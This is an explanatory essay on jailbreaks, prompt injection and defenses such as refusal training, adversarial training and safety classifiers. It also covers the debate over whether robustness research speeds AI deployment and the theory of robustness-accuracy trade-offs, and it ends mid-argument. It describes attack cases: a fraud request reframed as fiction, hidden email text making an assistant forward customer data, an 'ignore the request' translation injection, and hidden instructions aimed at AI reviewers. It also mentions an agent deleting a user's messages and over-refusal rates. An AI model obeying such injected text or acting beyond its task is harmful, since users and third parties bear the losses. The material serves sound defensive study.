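# Adversarial robustness and jailbreak defenses: protection against misuse or aid to commercial deployment

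## What jailbreaks, prompt injections and defenses against them are

Adversarial robustness is how well an AI model keeps behaving as intended when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. It is the central concern of adversarial machine learning, the study of how to attack and defend systems that learn from data. The field developed around spam filters and image classifiers, but its focus has since moved to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies now connect these models to email accounts, customer records and other software. Defenses against attacks can keep people from using a model to do harm, and can also make the model fit to sell.

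### One assistant and three ways it can fail

Suppose an online retailer rents a language model from an AI developer and sets it up as an assistant that reads the shop's email, answers shoppers in a chat window, looks up orders and issues refunds. Engineers would call this assistant an agent because it takes actions as well as writing text.

A man opens a retailer's chat window and asks for a message that will trick pensioners into giving up their card details. The assistant refuses. He recasts the request as a scene in a novel, and the assistant writes the message. He has used a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to do what its safeguards should block. Safeguards are measures meant to stop harmful use of a deployed model. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviors. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025),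 a catalog of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, classifies jailbreaks as "misuse enablement", where the attacker gets around restrictions that often exist to prevent harm to others. In this example, the harm would fall on the pensioners, while the retailer would lose a little computing time, and some reputation if the exchange became public.

Now a stranger sends the shop an email containing a line of invisible text, which instructs any AI system reading it to forward recent customer messages to an outside address. An employee asks the assistant to summarize the morning's mail, and the assistant forwards the messages. This is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in a web page, email or file against its user's interest. The attacker here is a third party, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that the person harmed is often the model's own user. In this example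 the retailer is harmed because it is accountable for leaking its customers' data.

The last failure can happen without an attacker. For example, a shopper might paste two order numbers into one message, half in Spanish and half in English, and the assistant could cancel the wrong order. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes a real case in which a Meta employee who works on AI safety had an agent that started deleting all her messages. Rescorla attributes such accidents and deliberate attacks to the same cause. Programmers write ordinary software as explicit rules, but a model's behavior comes from training, and nobody can reliably predict it for a new input, even one very close to the training examples.

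| Failure | Who causes it | Who is harmed | Does the paying business bear the loss? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreak | The user | Mostly outsiders | Seldom, apart from embarrassment |
| Prompt injection | A stranger whose text the model reads | The user, the business and its customers | Usually |
| Unreliability | Nobody | The user, the business and its customers | Usually |

The table is slightly oversimplified. A shopper who talks the assistant into a refund against the shop's rules has jailbroken it at the retailer's expense. A malicious email can contain instructions for an assistant to send copies of the email to everyone in the address book, spreading the damage well beyond the first victim. The last column still matters, because a business has a clear financial reason to pay for protection against its own losses, but a much weaker reason to pay for protecting pensioners from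 somebody else's fraud, unless the law or its reputation gives it one.

### From image classifiers to chatbots

Attacks on learning systems are older than modern neural networks. Vassilev and colleagues date the first known instances to theoretical work in 1988 and to 2004 studies of how spam could slip past simple filters. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues set off the current field with *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took an image that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network assign that label, while keeping every pixel within its normal range. For every network they studied and each image they tried, they found a change that people could hardly see. In one set of altered photographs, the network labeled every picture an ostrich. They called the altered images adversarial examples.

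In their experiments, a classifier still got 51% of handwritten digits right when random noise made them almost unreadable to people, but it got none right after much smaller changes chosen to fool it. So a model can handle messy everyday inputs well and still fail when someone deliberately looks for its weaknesses. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on separate data, so an attacker can develop an attack on one model and use it against another.

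A decade of work did not close the gap, and neither did greater skill at a task, at least in the board game Go. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes an attacking program that won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of the Go program KataGo, after training with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

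Language models brought the problem into commercial software. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*, the company privately warned OpenAI on 3 May 2022 that text fed to its model GPT-3 could override the instructions that came with it. In September, Riley Goodside showed the flaw publicly by asking GPT-3 to translate into French a sentence that told it to ignore the request and print a joke. GPT-3 printed the joke. A day later, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) named the attack "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an old attack in which a hacker types database commands into a form that expects, say, a user name. Within days, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that replied to any mention of remote work, and strangers got it to post threats against the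 president.

Database programmers solved a similar problem, SQL injection, by sending commands and data separately. Willison hoped for a similar fix for prompt injection, but concluded in 2023 that current language models made it extremely difficult, if not impossible. A model receives the retailer's instructions and the stranger's email as one stream of text, and the markers between them do not reliably stop it from following instructions in the email. In 2026 Willison was still sharing research in which models failed to tell privileged instructions from untrusted text.

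People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection. Willison (2024) complained of hearing "prompt injection" from people who meant jailbreaking. He made the same objection to an earlier edition of the NIST catalog in a note titled *Adversarial Machine Learning*. The 2025 edition treats a jailbreak as one kind of "direct prompting attack" and uses "indirect prompt injection" for instructions planted by a third party. The distinction matters because the two attacks have different victims and partly different remedies.

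The move to chatbots also made the research problem harder to define and measure, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position*. An attacker on an image classifier could change each pixel up to a small fixed limit, typically 8/255 of its range, and succeeded if the label came out wrong, so successes were easy to count. A jailbreaker can type anything and succeeds if the answer is "harmful", which has no formal definition. Even people struggle to judge harm, since a non-expert cannot tell whether a set of bomb instructions would work. Rando and colleagues add that the simpler image problem remains largely unsolved, and they doubt that another decade of work on the harder one will produce meaningful progress.

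### What the defenses do

Refusal training changes the model itself. A developer first trains the model on an enormous body of text, from which it picks up some dangerous knowledge. A second, much smaller round of training rewards good answers to ordinary requests and refusals of harmful ones. This changes the model's usual response but leaves the dangerous knowledge in place. Vassilev and colleagues describe two broad ways around refusal training. An attacker can phrase a request in a form that the refusal examples never covered but that the model still understands, or can make refusal conflict with something else the training rewarded, such as following the user's instructions. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, the attacker can train the refusals away. Rescorla considers this fairly easy to do with little loss of function.

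Adversarial training means training a model on inputs designed to make it fail, so that it learns to handle them. For an image classifier, the procedure searches for a small alteration that raises the model's error, adds the altered image to the training data with its correct label, and repeats. This search takes a lot of computation, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) made the method practical by introducing a fast way to generate the altered images. For a language model, developers collect jailbreaks that worked and train the model to refuse them. Some researchers alter the model's internal activations instead of its text, hoping to cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Neither approach guarantees robustness, because no one can define the full range of possible attacks on a chatbot.

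A safety classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that screens requests or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. The retailer's assistant might have one classifier checking each message before it reaches the main model and another checking each reply before the shopper sees it. A jailbreak then has to get past both classifiers as well as the main model. But a classifier is also a learned model and open to attack, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that it may have the same blind spots as the model it guards. It also protects only systems that the developer runs, because someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the classifier out.

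Designers limit an agent's permissions on the assumption that all of the above defenses will sometimes fail. Rescorla advises them to treat the model as if it were as malicious as possible, and to ask what it could then do. The retailer might let the assistant draft refunds but require an employee to approve them, or give outside mail to a separate model that has no access to customer records. These limits help against prompt injection and plain mistakes when the damage comes through the agent's actions, but they help much less when the harm is in the text it writes. Rescorla cites a researcher who found hidden instructions in 18 scientific manuscripts telling any AI reviewer to judge them favorably. Restricting a model's tools would not stop it from writing a favorable review, nor would it stop the fraudster in the chat window, who wants only text.

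These defenses do not work like ordinary software updates. Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023) explain in a workshop report, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, that repairing a flaw in a model may require retraining it, which costs money and can worsen its performance on ordinary inputs, and that some flaws may not be feasible to repair. They expect companies to keep systems with known weaknesses online and try to limit the damage.

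### How researchers measure robustness

Four numbers recur in this research, and the retailer's assistant can illustrate them. If the shop has it sort 100 ordinary emails into orders, returns and complaints, and it gets 92 right, its clean accuracy, the share of correct answers on ordinary inputs, is 92%. If an attacker rewords the same emails to confuse it, without changing what they mean, and it gets 61 right, its robust accuracy is 61%. If testers try 50 requests for forbidden help, each using a jailbreak, and 10 work, the attack success rate is 20%. If the assistant refuses 6 of 200 harmless questions, its false refusal rate is 3%.

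If the retailer adds a strict safety classifier, perhaps only 1 of the 50 jailbreaks succeeds, but the assistant now refuses 18 of the 200 harmless questions. The attack success rate has fallen to 2%, and the false refusal rate has tripled to 9%. Either number alone would be misleading. An assistant that refused everything would block every jailbreak but be useless. Rando and colleagues make this point about real evaluations, as does *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026).

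FAR.AI's article cites a leading defense for image classifiers with a clean accuracy of 74% and a robust accuracy of 43%, but the second figure holds only for pixel changes up to a stated size. There is no agreed equivalent of that limit for chatbots. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) notes that researchers use "robustness" to mean either that a model's output stays stable when its input changes slightly or that the model keeps to its developer's intentions. Robust accuracy is closer to the first meaning, and attack success rate is closer to the second.

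Measured attack success also depends on the judge, which is usually another language model. Rando and colleagues complain that many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if its content is harmless. Maple and colleagues compared their automated judges with human ratings and found that the judges also tended to label safe answers unsafe. Their results therefore show only roughly how much jailbreaks matter. Across eight open-weight systems, jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%. Three of the systems gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. They may be robust, or they may just refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for.

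### Preventing harm or selling products

Four days after naming prompt injection, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he was excited about building things on language models, but wanted to be confident he could secure his software before shipping it. For a developer like him, a good defense both prevents harm and removes the reason to wait. An AI company's safety classifier has the same two effects on a larger scale, because keeping weapons advice from strangers also reassures a regulator or a cautious corporate buyer. Sales to such buyers bring in revenue that can pay for larger models. Does work on these defenses mainly prevent harm, or does it mainly bring products to market sooner?

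## Two ways safety research can speed up AI, and the argument over robustness

Work on jailbreaks could speed up AI development in two ways. It could bring products to market sooner, and a researcher trying to harden a model might discover a training method that makes models better at everything. People who argue about safety research often use the word "capabilities" for both effects, which causes some of their disagreement.

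### What counts as a capability externality

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) apply the idea to AI safety in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. They use "capability externality" to mean an increase in general AI capability that safety research causes as a side effect. Their examples of general capability include accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and decision making in typical environments. "X-risk" means existential risk, the risk of permanently curtailing humanity's potential.

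Hendrycks and Mazeika explain the idea with three models. Model A is the starting point, which could be the email-sorting assistant with 92% clean accuracy and 61% robust accuracy. A researcher trying to raise the robust accuracy might produce model B, which reaches 70% under attack and still gets 92% of ordinary mail right, or model C, which also reaches 70% under attack but gets 95% of ordinary mail right. The extra three points of clean accuracy are the externality. Model B is plainly an improvement in safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika are less sure about model C, because a more intelligent model can avoid more mistakes but can also do more damage if someone misdirects it.

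They do not call capability bad in itself, but they advise safety researchers to improve the balance between safety and capability, and preferably to leave general capability alone, since plenty of other people are already advancing it. To check, a researcher should measure the effect on both the safety metric and something that tracks general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. The second measurement matters because safety and capability often improve together. Pretraining, the first and largest round of training, makes models more accurate and also improves several measures of robustness, while a researcher trying to make models more truthful may end up making them more knowledgeable.

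This test compares a model's scores before and after applying a method to it. It does not cover what happens once a company sells the model. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider a related objection, that safety work creates a false impression of safety and so leads companies to deploy models earlier. They reply that many companies currently have no credible safety effort, though the field should guard against a false sense of security later. In another version of the objection, the defense works, customers are right to trust it, and their money pays for a more powerful model.

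### The risk sheet for adversarial training

Hendrycks and Mazeika also wrote the x-risk sheet, a 15-item questionnaire that researchers can use to examine their own papers. One of their worked examples covers the 2018 paper by Madry and colleagues that made adversarial training a common baseline for defending image classifiers.

The safety benefit they describe concerns a future AI system trained to get high scores from a second model, which stands in for human judgment. The system may find behavior that the second model scores highly but people would hate, much as an attacker finds an altered photograph that a classifier labels an ostrich. A second model that withstands such searches would be safer to learn from. This benefit has little to do with fraud or weapons, so the four premises below, which concern misuse, leave it out. Anyone who expects it to be large would need to add it to the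 benefits of robustness research.

According to the sheet, adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean inputs and makes training considerably more expensive. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore ticked the box for competitive pressures, which is for work that trades off strongly against intelligence, other capabilities or economic utility. They add that most real-world image classifiers don't use adversarial training for these reasons, and they hope cheaper methods will eventually persuade companies that the added security is worth paying for.

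In response to another item, about how the work might hasten general capabilities or existential risks, they concede that other researchers had used adversarial training to improve the overall performance of language models. They call this a one-off improvement with limited potential for further gains, and they left the capability boxes empty because the gain was not part of the paper under review. Hendrycks gives a similar account in a series of posts called Pragmatic AI Safety, but adds that adversarial examples written by people, unlike automated attacks, do seem to make text models more capable.

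Counting externalities one paper at a time can miss some. If one group invents a defense and another group finds that it raises test scores, the inventors can honestly report no externality even though the line of research produced one.

The item about hastening risk is also broad enough to include earlier sales, but the answer for adversarial training addresses only capability. That was reasonable for this method in 2022, since a defense that made products worse and more expensive was unlikely to open any markets. These drawbacks kept both its externality and its adoption low. If they shrank enough for companies to adopt the method, as Hendrycks and Mazeika hope, clean accuracy might still not improve, but the effect on sales could become large.

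### Separating the two channels

Robustness research can speed up AI through technical spillover, where the methods themselves make models more capable, and through the deployment effect, where robustness makes a model easier to sell or release without making it more capable.

The deployment effect may still raise general capability if the added revenue pays for a larger model, so it too can cause a capability externality in a broad sense. But the increase shows up in a different model, perhaps a year later, so running benchmarks (standard tests of ability) on the model that received the defense would not reveal it. A researcher can measure technical spillover by running a set of tests on two versions of a model. The deployment effect is much harder to measure because it requires estimating what customers, regulators and investors would have done without the defense.

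Technical spillover also spreads more easily, because any laboratory can copy a published training method, even a laboratory that sells nothing. Researchers can often avoid spillover by choosing a different topic or method, but the deployment effect is hard to avoid unless they build defenses that nobody wants to use.

### Christiano and Hendrycks on the meaning of "capabilities"

In January 2023 the journalist Connie Loizos interviewed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*, Altman complains that people treat capabilities work and alignment work (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) as separate directions. He says "they're almost the same thing", because progress on each has helped the other.

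Paul Christiano, who had led early work at OpenAI on training language models from human ratings, responded in the comments. He rejected the idea that making AI more capable generally makes it safer. He argued that the important thing is how safe systems are when they reach a given level of capability, and that reaching that level faster does not help. But he agreed that much safety work makes AI more useful, and he gave robustness as one of his two main examples. Some people concerned with safety conclude that such work does net harm. Christiano thought avoiding it would be a bad trade, because researchers would give up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays in adoption.

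Dan Hendrycks replied that most research on adversarial robustness has no side effects on general capabilities. Christiano agreed that this was true of some of the research. But he wrote that unreliability keeps AI out of many applications, so any work that makes practical systems more robust will have the side effect of making products more valuable.

Hendrycks rejected that sense of the word and used "general capabilities" to mean broadly useful abilities such as prediction, reasoning and planning. A product can gain value without gaining any of these. He defended the narrower meaning because researchers can measure general capability and because it is the dominant factor in AI development. His example was ImageNet accuracy, which predicts performance on many other visual tasks. Defenses against adversarial examples lower it. He added that if robustness work ever became the best way to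 raise that accuracy, capabilities researchers would take it up in large numbers and safety researchers should move on to something else.

Hendrycks also quoted a passage from one of his earlier essays, where he conceded most of Christiano's factual point. He wrote that companies are more likely to deploy systems that people regard as safe, so even a pure gain in safety could bring existential risks closer. He called this "a very small effect" compared with working directly on capabilities. He added that objecting to every such effect would also mean objecting to public discussion of existential risk, which draws attention and investment to AI. The passage follows a plot of image accuracy against a safety measure in the original essay. The plot supports the advice to measure effects on capability, but the essay gives no estimate of the commercial effect.

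The two men agree that robustness can increase sales, but disagree about whether to call the result a capability externality. Hendrycks's definition is more useful for judging a technical method, because two laboratories could apply it and get the same answer. It does not settle whether the commercial effect is small. His argument that the worry proves too much shows only that some acceleration is not enough reason to reject a line of research. His comparison with capabilities research does not help somebody decide whether to work on jailbreak defenses, because that depends on whether the acceleration outweighs the misuse prevented. Defenses could speed up AI far less than building a better model would and still do more harm than good if they prevented very little misuse.

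In the same thread, Hendrycks gave an example that is hard to reconcile with "very small". He held that an alignment team at OpenAI had been instrumental in bringing forward ChatGPT, which pushed Google to compete harder and drew many billions of dollars into AI. He would class some of this as technical spillover, because users prefer smarter models and training on their preferences therefore tends to make models smarter. But the competition and investment resulted from the product's success. Christiano thought critics should object to the step where a company deliberately generates excitement about a product. He contrasted this with Anthropic, which had trained a very similar assistant earlier and used it for research without publicity.

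### The deployment argument in four premises

Neither Christiano nor Hendrycks holds that robustness research does more harm than good. A critic who does hold this, and who relies on the deployment effect, needs four premises:

1. Weak robustness holds back sales or releases of AI models.
2. Extra research removes that barrier sooner than it would otherwise fall.
3. The added revenue pays for faster scaling, meaning that companies train larger models earlier.
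4. The harm of faster scaling exceeds the harm of the misuse that the defenses prevent.

*When is AI safety research harmful* makes a shorter argument with a different conclusion. It starts from the claim that safety research makes AI do what people want, which makes companies more likely to deploy it. If safety is very hard to achieve, the systems that people believe are safe at that point are probably unsafe. The danger here comes from the product that the research helped to sell, whereas in the four-premise version the product may be perfectly safe and the danger comes from its successors.

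The 2023 interview contains evidence for and against the premise that weak robustness holds back sales or releases. Altman said that OpenAI would release GPT-4, then unreleased, once it was confident it could do so safely, and Loizos mentioned that Google had told employees its own system was too imperfect and could harm the company's reputation. But Altman also said that outside developers had access to the model behind ChatGPT for about ten months before OpenAI built the chatbot, and that they mostly hadn't built anything like it, though OpenAI had urged them to. In that case, a good product seems to have been what was missing. The premise would be false if companies released models and customers bought them just as quickly with weak defenses as with strong ones.

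A survey in which buyers say they worry about security would not be enough to establish it, because people often buy things they worry about. Evidence about unreliability in general, which was Christiano's word, would not be enough either. For example, a bank may keep an assistant away from its accounts because the assistant misreads account numbers, which research on jailbreaks and prompt injection would not necessarily fix.

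The claim that research removes the barrier early depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose a defense persuades a bank to buy an AI agent in July, and another team would have produced an equally good defense by the following January. The research then brought the purchase forward by six months, so it is responsible for six months of fees and not for everything the bank spends afterwards. The claim would be false if competing companies would have produced the defense almost as soon, or if customers were about to stop caring about robustness.

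People have already had this argument over reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which human ratings of a model's answers guide its further training. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defends having worked on the method from 2017 to 2020. He argues that RLHF was not yet very important to company revenue, that training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that it was increasingly certain somebody would have developed RLHF anyway. In the comments, one critic replied that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and the much less popular GPT-3. Others attributed ChatGPT's popularity to its free and convenient chat window. The critic later cited Sydney, the erratic chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, as a product that used the next best training method and was, in his view, economically unviable. This would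 have been good evidence, but it relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained Sydney.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* makes a more general objection to Christiano. It argues that markets find improvements quickly only under heavy competition, and that before ChatGPT few researchers worked at the cutting edge of machine learning and they faced little commercial pressure, so an easy improvement could have gone unused for some time. This objection has some force for RLHF in 2017 but less for a defense that paying customers are already asking for, because companies that want those customers have a strong reason to build it themselves. Hendrycks also gives adversarial robustness the lowest of three ratings for neglect because many researchers work on it, although he notes that academics rarely study large systems because they lack the computing power.

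A critic who applies this reasoning to the harms of the research must also apply it to the benefits. If others would have built the same defense six months later, the research prevented only six months of misuse and brought forward only six months of sales. One of Christiano's critics concluded that work that someone else would have done anyway must be neutral. Christiano answered that doing things sooner, and in a different way, is the main effect of most science and engineering.

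Added revenue speeds up scaling only if it leads companies to train larger models earlier than they otherwise would. It might not, because investors may already supply as much money as a company can use, or the company may be waiting for chips or electricity. A sale can also leave total spending on AI unchanged, as when a bank chooses one developer's agent over a rival's. Evidence that training budgets do not respond to revenue would refute the premise. Christiano expected the whole effect to be small. He guessed in the thread that safety researchers who ignored externalities entirely would speed up overall progress by less than 1%.

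The final comparison between harms is the hardest to test. Christiano suggested judging research by a quantity that can be written

value = S − X × A,

where S is the progress in safety, A is the acceleration of AI development, and X is the harm of a unit of acceleration measured in units of safety. The first three premises are about whether A is above zero and how large it is. The last one is that X × A exceeds S, if S counts the misuse prevented. To illustrate, Christiano compared a project that yields one unit of safety and no capability with another that yields ten units of safety and one of capability, and he preferred the second. If a unit of capability brings a unit of acceleration, that preference is right whenever 10 − X is greater than 1, so whenever X is below 9. A researcher who looked only at the ratio of safety to capability would choose the first project, however little it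 achieved.

Hendrycks agreed that the ratio makes a poor rule for decisions, but he drew the opposite lesson. Researchers have strong incentives to make models more powerful and can talk themselves into thinking that a trade is worthwhile, so he wanted them to aim for almost no capability externality. *A note about differential technological development* also rejects the defense that research is good on balance because it advances alignment more than capabilities. Its argument concerns serial time, the time needed for work that people must do in sequence. If the necessary research takes 25 years however many people join in, and human-level AI is 26 years away, then shortening the wait by two years is disastrous. On this view X is not a constant, because the same small acceleration may be harmless or disastrous depending on how close the deadline is.

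Altman would dispute that faster scaling does harm. In the interview, he described the safest world as one in which human-level AI arrives soon but then develops slowly. If he is right, the argument fails even if robustness research speeds up scaling. It would also fail if the research sped up scaling by only a few days and the defenses stopped even one serious attack.

### Three test cases

Suppose a developer adds a safety classifier that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. The main model answers every benchmark question as before, except perhaps for a few harmless biology questions that the classifier blocks by mistake, so there is no technical spillover. Few customers would choose a product for this feature. But the developer may have promised not to release a powerful model without such a filter, or a regulator may require one. In either case, the classifier has a deployment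 effect because it allows the model to be released.

The size of both effects depends on what the developer would have done without the filter. Suppose the filter stops 95% of dangerous requests. If the developer would have released the model anyway, the filter prevents 95% of the misuse and does not speed up AI development. If the developer would have withheld the model, the filter makes the release possible, which brings new revenue and the 5% of misuse that the filter misses. If the developer would only have delayed the release, the effects fall somewhere in between. Anyone who credits the filter with preventing misuse or blames it for acceleration therefore has to say what the developer would otherwise have done.

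Christiano's point best fits the case of a bank's agent that reads customers' emails and makes payments. The bank might not let the agent make payments without a defense against prompt injection, so such a defense could have a large effect on deployment. As with the retailer's assistant, the defense mostly prevents losses to the buyer. If it only limits what the agent may do, the model's benchmark scores do not change, and a researcher applying the test from Hendrycks and Mazeika would report no externality.

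The case is less clear if the developer instead trains the model to follow its user's instructions and ignore a stranger's. The risk sheet lists "executing clear instructions" as a general capability. A model that learned to track whose instructions it is following might also do better at long, complicated tasks that involve no attacker, which would be technical spillover. Training that only made the model suspicious of emails would not have this effect. The developer would have to test the model on ordinary tasks to find out which had happened.

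Finally, suppose researchers working on adversarial training find a trick that raises a language model's scores on ordinary benchmarks. This is technical spillover even if the model never goes on sale. The improved model will probably sell better too, but those extra sales would come from its greater capability, so they are not a deployment effect as defined here. A critic of this work doesn't need the premises about barriers and revenue, and can directly compare the harm of more capable models with the benefit of more robust ones.

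## When robustness costs accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes an image classifier better at resisting attacks and worse at recognizing ordinary pictures. Since 2018 researchers have disagreed about whether this loss of accuracy is inherent in the task or comes from training methods. If the loss persisted, technical spillover would stay low and fewer businesses would want a robust classifier.

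### Training against the worst case

The standard form of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the work that Hendrycks and Mazeika examined in their risk sheet. Mądry and colleagues treat training as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E₍x,y₎∼D [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and D is the population of images the classifier might be given. θ is the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. δ is the attacker's change to the pixels, and S is the set of allowed changes, typically those that move no pixel by more than 8/255 of its range. L is the loss, which measures how wrong the network's answer is, and E is the average over all images. The inner part is the attack, which finds the allowed change that raises the loss most for each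 image. The outer part is the training, which finds the parameters that keep the average of these losses as low as possible.

To find that change, a program works out whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the loss, adjusts the values slightly, pulls back any that have changed too much, and repeats.

If the loss is small even for the worst allowed change, no allowed change can fool the network. This guarantee depends on the attack finding the worst change. Mądry and colleagues tested whether it does by starting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at very similar losses, with no outliers, which suggests other attacks of the same general kind would not do much better. They also found that a network needs considerably more capacity to resist attacks than to classify ordinary images.

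Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defended classifiers with a fixed set of four attacks, lists an ordinary network with a clean accuracy (on unaltered images) of 94.78% and a robust accuracy (on attacked images) of 0%. The network from Mądry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44.04%, but its clean accuracy is 87.14%, so it misclassifies about 8 more unaltered images in every 100 than the ordinary network does.

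### Choosing the exchange rate

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, gave designers a way to choose how much accuracy to give up. They split the errors a classifier makes under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of ordinary inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right, but that lie so close to the border between two classes that an allowed change could push them across. Their training method, TRADES, minimizes the average of

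L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) × max L(f(x), f(x′)),

where f(x) is the network's output for the original image and f(x′) is its output for the attacker's version. The first term penalizes wrong answers on ordinary images. The second penalizes any change in the output under attack, whether or not the original answer was right. A designer who raises the weight 1/λ gives up clean accuracy for robust accuracy.

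With a weight of 0.1, the CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 91.31% and a robust accuracy of 26.53%. Raising the weight to 1 lowered clean accuracy to 87.01% and raised robust accuracy to 44.68%, a gain of about four points for each point lost. Raising it to 5 gave 81.72% and 50.64%, a gain of only about one point for each further point lost. On handwritten digits, an easier task, clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a point across the whole range of weights.

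### A task where the cost is unavoidable

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed an artificial task in which every classifier faces a trade-off between robustness and accuracy. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal chance. One strong feature equals the label with probability p, for example 95%. Each of d weak features is drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on a tiny number η if the label is +1 and on −η if it is −1.

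If there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 reduces the noise to 0.01, so the average has the right sign about 99.9% of the time. An ordinary classifier will therefore rely on the weak features, which together are much more accurate than the strong one.

An attacker who can shift every feature by 2η, here 0.06, can move the center of each weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03. The weak features then look exactly like those of the other class, and a classifier that uses their average is right only about 0.1% of the time. The same shift hardly affects the strong feature, whose value is either +1 or −1.

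Tsipras and colleagues prove that this problem affects every possible classifier for the task. If the attacker can shift features by at least 2η, a classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

δp/(1 − p).

Here δ is an error rate, no longer a change to an image. With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.01 × 0.95/0.05, or 19%.

Counting examples shows where the 19% comes from. Among 10,000 ordinary examples, the strong feature is misleading in about 500. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes at most 100 mistakes, so it can follow the strong feature over the weak ones in at most 100 of those 500 cases, or 20%. If an attacker reverses the weak features everywhere, they disagree with the strong feature in the 9,500 examples where it is correct. The classifier still follows the strong feature at most 20% of the time, so it gets at most 1,900 of these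 right. In the other 500, all the features point the wrong way. If the classifier's 100 clean mistakes all came from following the strong feature over the weak ones, it follows the features whenever they agree, so it gets none of these right. Its robust accuracy is at most 1,900 out of 10,000, or 19%.

A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy, as long as the attacker can only shift features by less than 1. For a standard type of linear classifier, Tsipras and colleagues prove that adversarial training produces this classifier, while ordinary training produces one with over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. More data would not help, because no classifier for this task can score above 99% on both.

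The theorem shows that robustness inherently reduces accuracy in some tasks, but not that recognizing photographs is one of them. It assumes that the strongly predictive feature is sometimes wrong and that the attack is large enough to reverse the weakly predictive ones. Tsipras and colleagues did find a similar pattern in a simple linear classifier for handwritten digits. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels only weakly related to the label, while adversarial training gave those pixels none.

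### Why photographs may be different

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart the classes are in four collections of real images. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single pixel value, the same measure researchers use to limit attacks. In CIFAR-10, the two closest training images with different labels were 0.212 apart on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, while the usual attack can change a pixel by only 0.031. The classes in the other collections were also far enough apart after they removed a few duplicates and very noisy images.

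They then proved that such a gap is enough for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. Suppose images from different classes are always at least 2r apart, and a classifier assigns each image to the nearest class. If an attacker moves an image by less than r, it stays within r of its own class and more than r from any other, so the classifier still assigns it to the right class. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, more than three times the size of the usual attack.

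This classifier has to know every possible image in each class, whereas a real one has to learn from a limited sample. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that they measured only collections of images, and that the full population may contain closer pairs. They argue that the artificial task is unrealistic because its classes overlap. Its weak features follow bell curves, which have no end, so any combination of them can occur with either label. Tsipras and colleagues had partly anticipated this reply. They wrote that even where a perfect classifier exists, networks may owe their high scores to fragile features, in which case robust training would lower those scores. The two results are compatible, since Yang and colleagues studied which classifiers exist, while Tsipras and colleagues studied what a network loses when it gives up fragile features.

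Yang and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to training methods, and their experiments support this explanation. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a network correctly classified about 93% of its training images under attack, but only 44% of new images. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to discourage memorization, raised the robust accuracy of one TRADES network from 48.58% to 52.32%. Clean accuracy stayed at about 85%, compared with 94% for an ordinary network.

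### How more data narrows the gap

Adding correctly labeled examples to the training data can make a model worse. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) explains how, using linear regression. Suppose the right answer equals the first of two features and the second is irrelevant, so the correct weights are 1 and 0. A learner with no information about either feature starts with weights of 0 and 0. It is then trained on one extra example, in which both features equal 1 and the answer, correctly, is 1. Many pairs of weights fit this example, and a learner designed to keep weights small picks 0.5 and 0.5.

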